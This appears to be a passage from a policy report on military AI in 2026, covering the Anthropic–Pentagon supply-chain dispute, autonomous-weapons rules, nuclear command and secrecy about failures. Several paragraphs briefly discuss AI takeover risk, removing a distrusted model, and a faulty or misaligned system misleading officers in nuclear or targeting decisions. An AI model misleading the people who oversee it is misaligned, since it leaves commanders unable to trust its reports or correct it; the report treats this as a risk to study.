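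Two courts have reached opposite conclusions, though about designations under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that one designation, which labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order forbidding military contractors to do business with it. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to Popular AI (2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

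On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

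The Pentagon's worry about a model stopping in the middle of an operation is reasonable, because a commander needs to know in advance what a system will do. But a buyer can plan around a contract that rules out certain uses from the start, unlike a model that refuses without warning. Anthropic's position also has a weakness, since a private company that can veto military uses has a power that voters never gave it.

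The refusal kept Claude out of autonomous weapons, but other companies' models took on its work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT better and found Grok much faster. This matters for the risk of takeover because one supplier's limits don't keep AI in general out of a position if the customer just switches suppliers. A law or an agreement among the suppliers might keep it out.

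The dispute also shows how hard it can be to remove a model. The 180 days ended on 2 September. Eight days later, Michael estimated that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of the work on its classified systems to other models, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The Pentagon had replaced the model it distrusted in Maven, its most important command system, months earlier, but clearing out the rest took more than six months, with a court case under way and good substitutes available. It was also replacing one AI with another. Giving the work back to people would probably have been much harder if officers had grown used to 5,000 targets a day.

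Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". He worried about falling behind if that model stopped improving, but using several models should also reduce the risk of systems all failing in the same way, particularly if officers compare the models' answers.

### Human judgement and the law

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions for some defensive systems. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. American officers often say they want humans "in the loop", but Scharre notes this isn't official policy.

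Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) observes that the key phrase has never had a clear definition. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would define it more precisely. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and switch to manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The committee also endorsed autonomous weapons in general and urged the Pentagon to make the most of them. The bill would make the Pentagon's testing office responsible for checking these systems. The Pentagon had proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

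People also disagree about what the rules cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, says that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Under this report's definition, the clearest examples are defences that warships have carried since at least the 1980s, which can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves once the crew has switched them on. A drone with terminal guidance does not qualify because a pilot picks its target, and Maven does not qualify because it isn't a weapon. A ban on autonomous weapons could therefore fail to cover the position with the most leverage.

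International rules are further away. On 21 November 2026, a Geneva conference of the 128 countries in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that decisions there require consensus and that the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The United States prefers voluntary norms, while Russia says the existing laws of war are enough. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

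The countries agreed that a group of experts should draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and they will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate for a treaty. Armies can keep buying such weapons during the two years of drafting.

### Nuclear weapons

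Governments have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France did so in 2022, and President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use them. These are political promises that no outsider can verify. The Senate committee's draft would go further by banning the use of AI, under American law, for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It omits the ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

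The quality of a human decision depends on the information behind it. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles to Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty. Petrov knew that the system was new, thought that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and learned that ground radar had detected nothing. He correctly reported a malfunction. An officer might find it harder to doubt a warning system that had been correct for 20 years.

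Scharre accepts that AI could help here. Leaders may have only minutes to respond to a warning, and better analysis could give them more time and reduce false alarms. But promising to keep a person in charge of the launch does not prevent a faulty or misaligned system from misleading that person. RAND researchers also took this danger seriously in their extinction study.

### Speed against inertia

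Scharre fears that competition will push people out of military decisions even if commanders want to keep them in. Some Chinese scholars use the term "battlefield singularity" for the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to control. If one side's machines react faster, the other side may have to automate to keep up, even if it expects worse decisions. People would then be able to change the general plan but not intervene in the moment.

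Something similar has happened in financial markets, where trading programs have caused sudden crashes before anyone could react. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too violently, but nobody can halt a war that way. Scharre worries about a "flash war", in which two automated forces respond to each other so quickly that a small clash escalates. That would be an accident rather than an AI takeover, but the two are connected because a military that has to fight at machine speed gives up the time in which people might notice that an AI is misbehaving.

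Steckler's study gives reasons to expect slower change, at least in the United States. He sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. The best object-recognition models that fit on a drone perform about 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions. US Marines fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. The Navy captures only a tiny fraction of the data its ships produce, and the Army took 12 years to introduce a new fitness test. Mass-producing drones would require non-Chinese parts that don't yet exist.

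The two views conflict less than they seem to. Scharre expects the battlefield singularity, if it comes, to take several decades, while Steckler is mostly writing about the near future. Steckler also thinks a total war with a country such as China would remove most of the obstacles, though perhaps not in time to help. That supports Scharre's view that militaries change when they learn what works in battle.

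The obstacles are also weaker for software than for machines. GenAI.mil took 54 days to go from order to working service, and its users didn't have to wait for a factory to build it. Steckler agrees that software is easier to build and spread, but expects it to meet some of the same resistance. His strongest evidence is therefore about autonomous drones, while general models can reach command systems much sooner. In 2030, a military could still fly mostly crewed aircraft but depend heavily on AI to decide where to send them.

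Political pressure to adopt military AI is also growing. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that the president told the armed forces in June to adopt AI faster. In September, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th top-level command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new command with its own staff could overcome some of the inertia that Steckler describes. It could also set common safety standards, or put more autonomous weapons under the same software.

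Orders from senior leaders do not always change much. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee still complained that the military was slow to buy new technology and apply lessons from recent wars. Steckler wants to keep some of the obstacles to adoption, particularly testing and human authority over the use of force, because soldiers won't use systems they don't trust. The proposed cut to the testing office would weaken that testing.

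### Failures that outsiders cannot see

Nobody publishes how often Maven suggests the wrong target, whereas Californian regulators publish data on how often Waymo's cars need help, and anyone in San Francisco could film the cars that stopped during the power cut. The figure of 5,000 targets a day comes from an official and doesn't measure accuracy. Claude was reportedly used in the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but its role remains unclear.

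Even the contracts are hard to obtain. The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Armed forces have good reasons for some of this secrecy, since an enemy who knew how a targeting system failed could exploit the weakness. But secrecy may hide both failures and safeguards that work, so outside researchers can't tell whether a lack of known failures means that the systems work well.

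Secrecy could also keep developers from learning from failures. If a model misled officers on a classified network, its developer might not receive the records needed to find the cause, even though the same model might be doing similar work for other customers. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would help the Pentagon notice patterns, but outsiders would benefit only if the Pentagon released some of the data.
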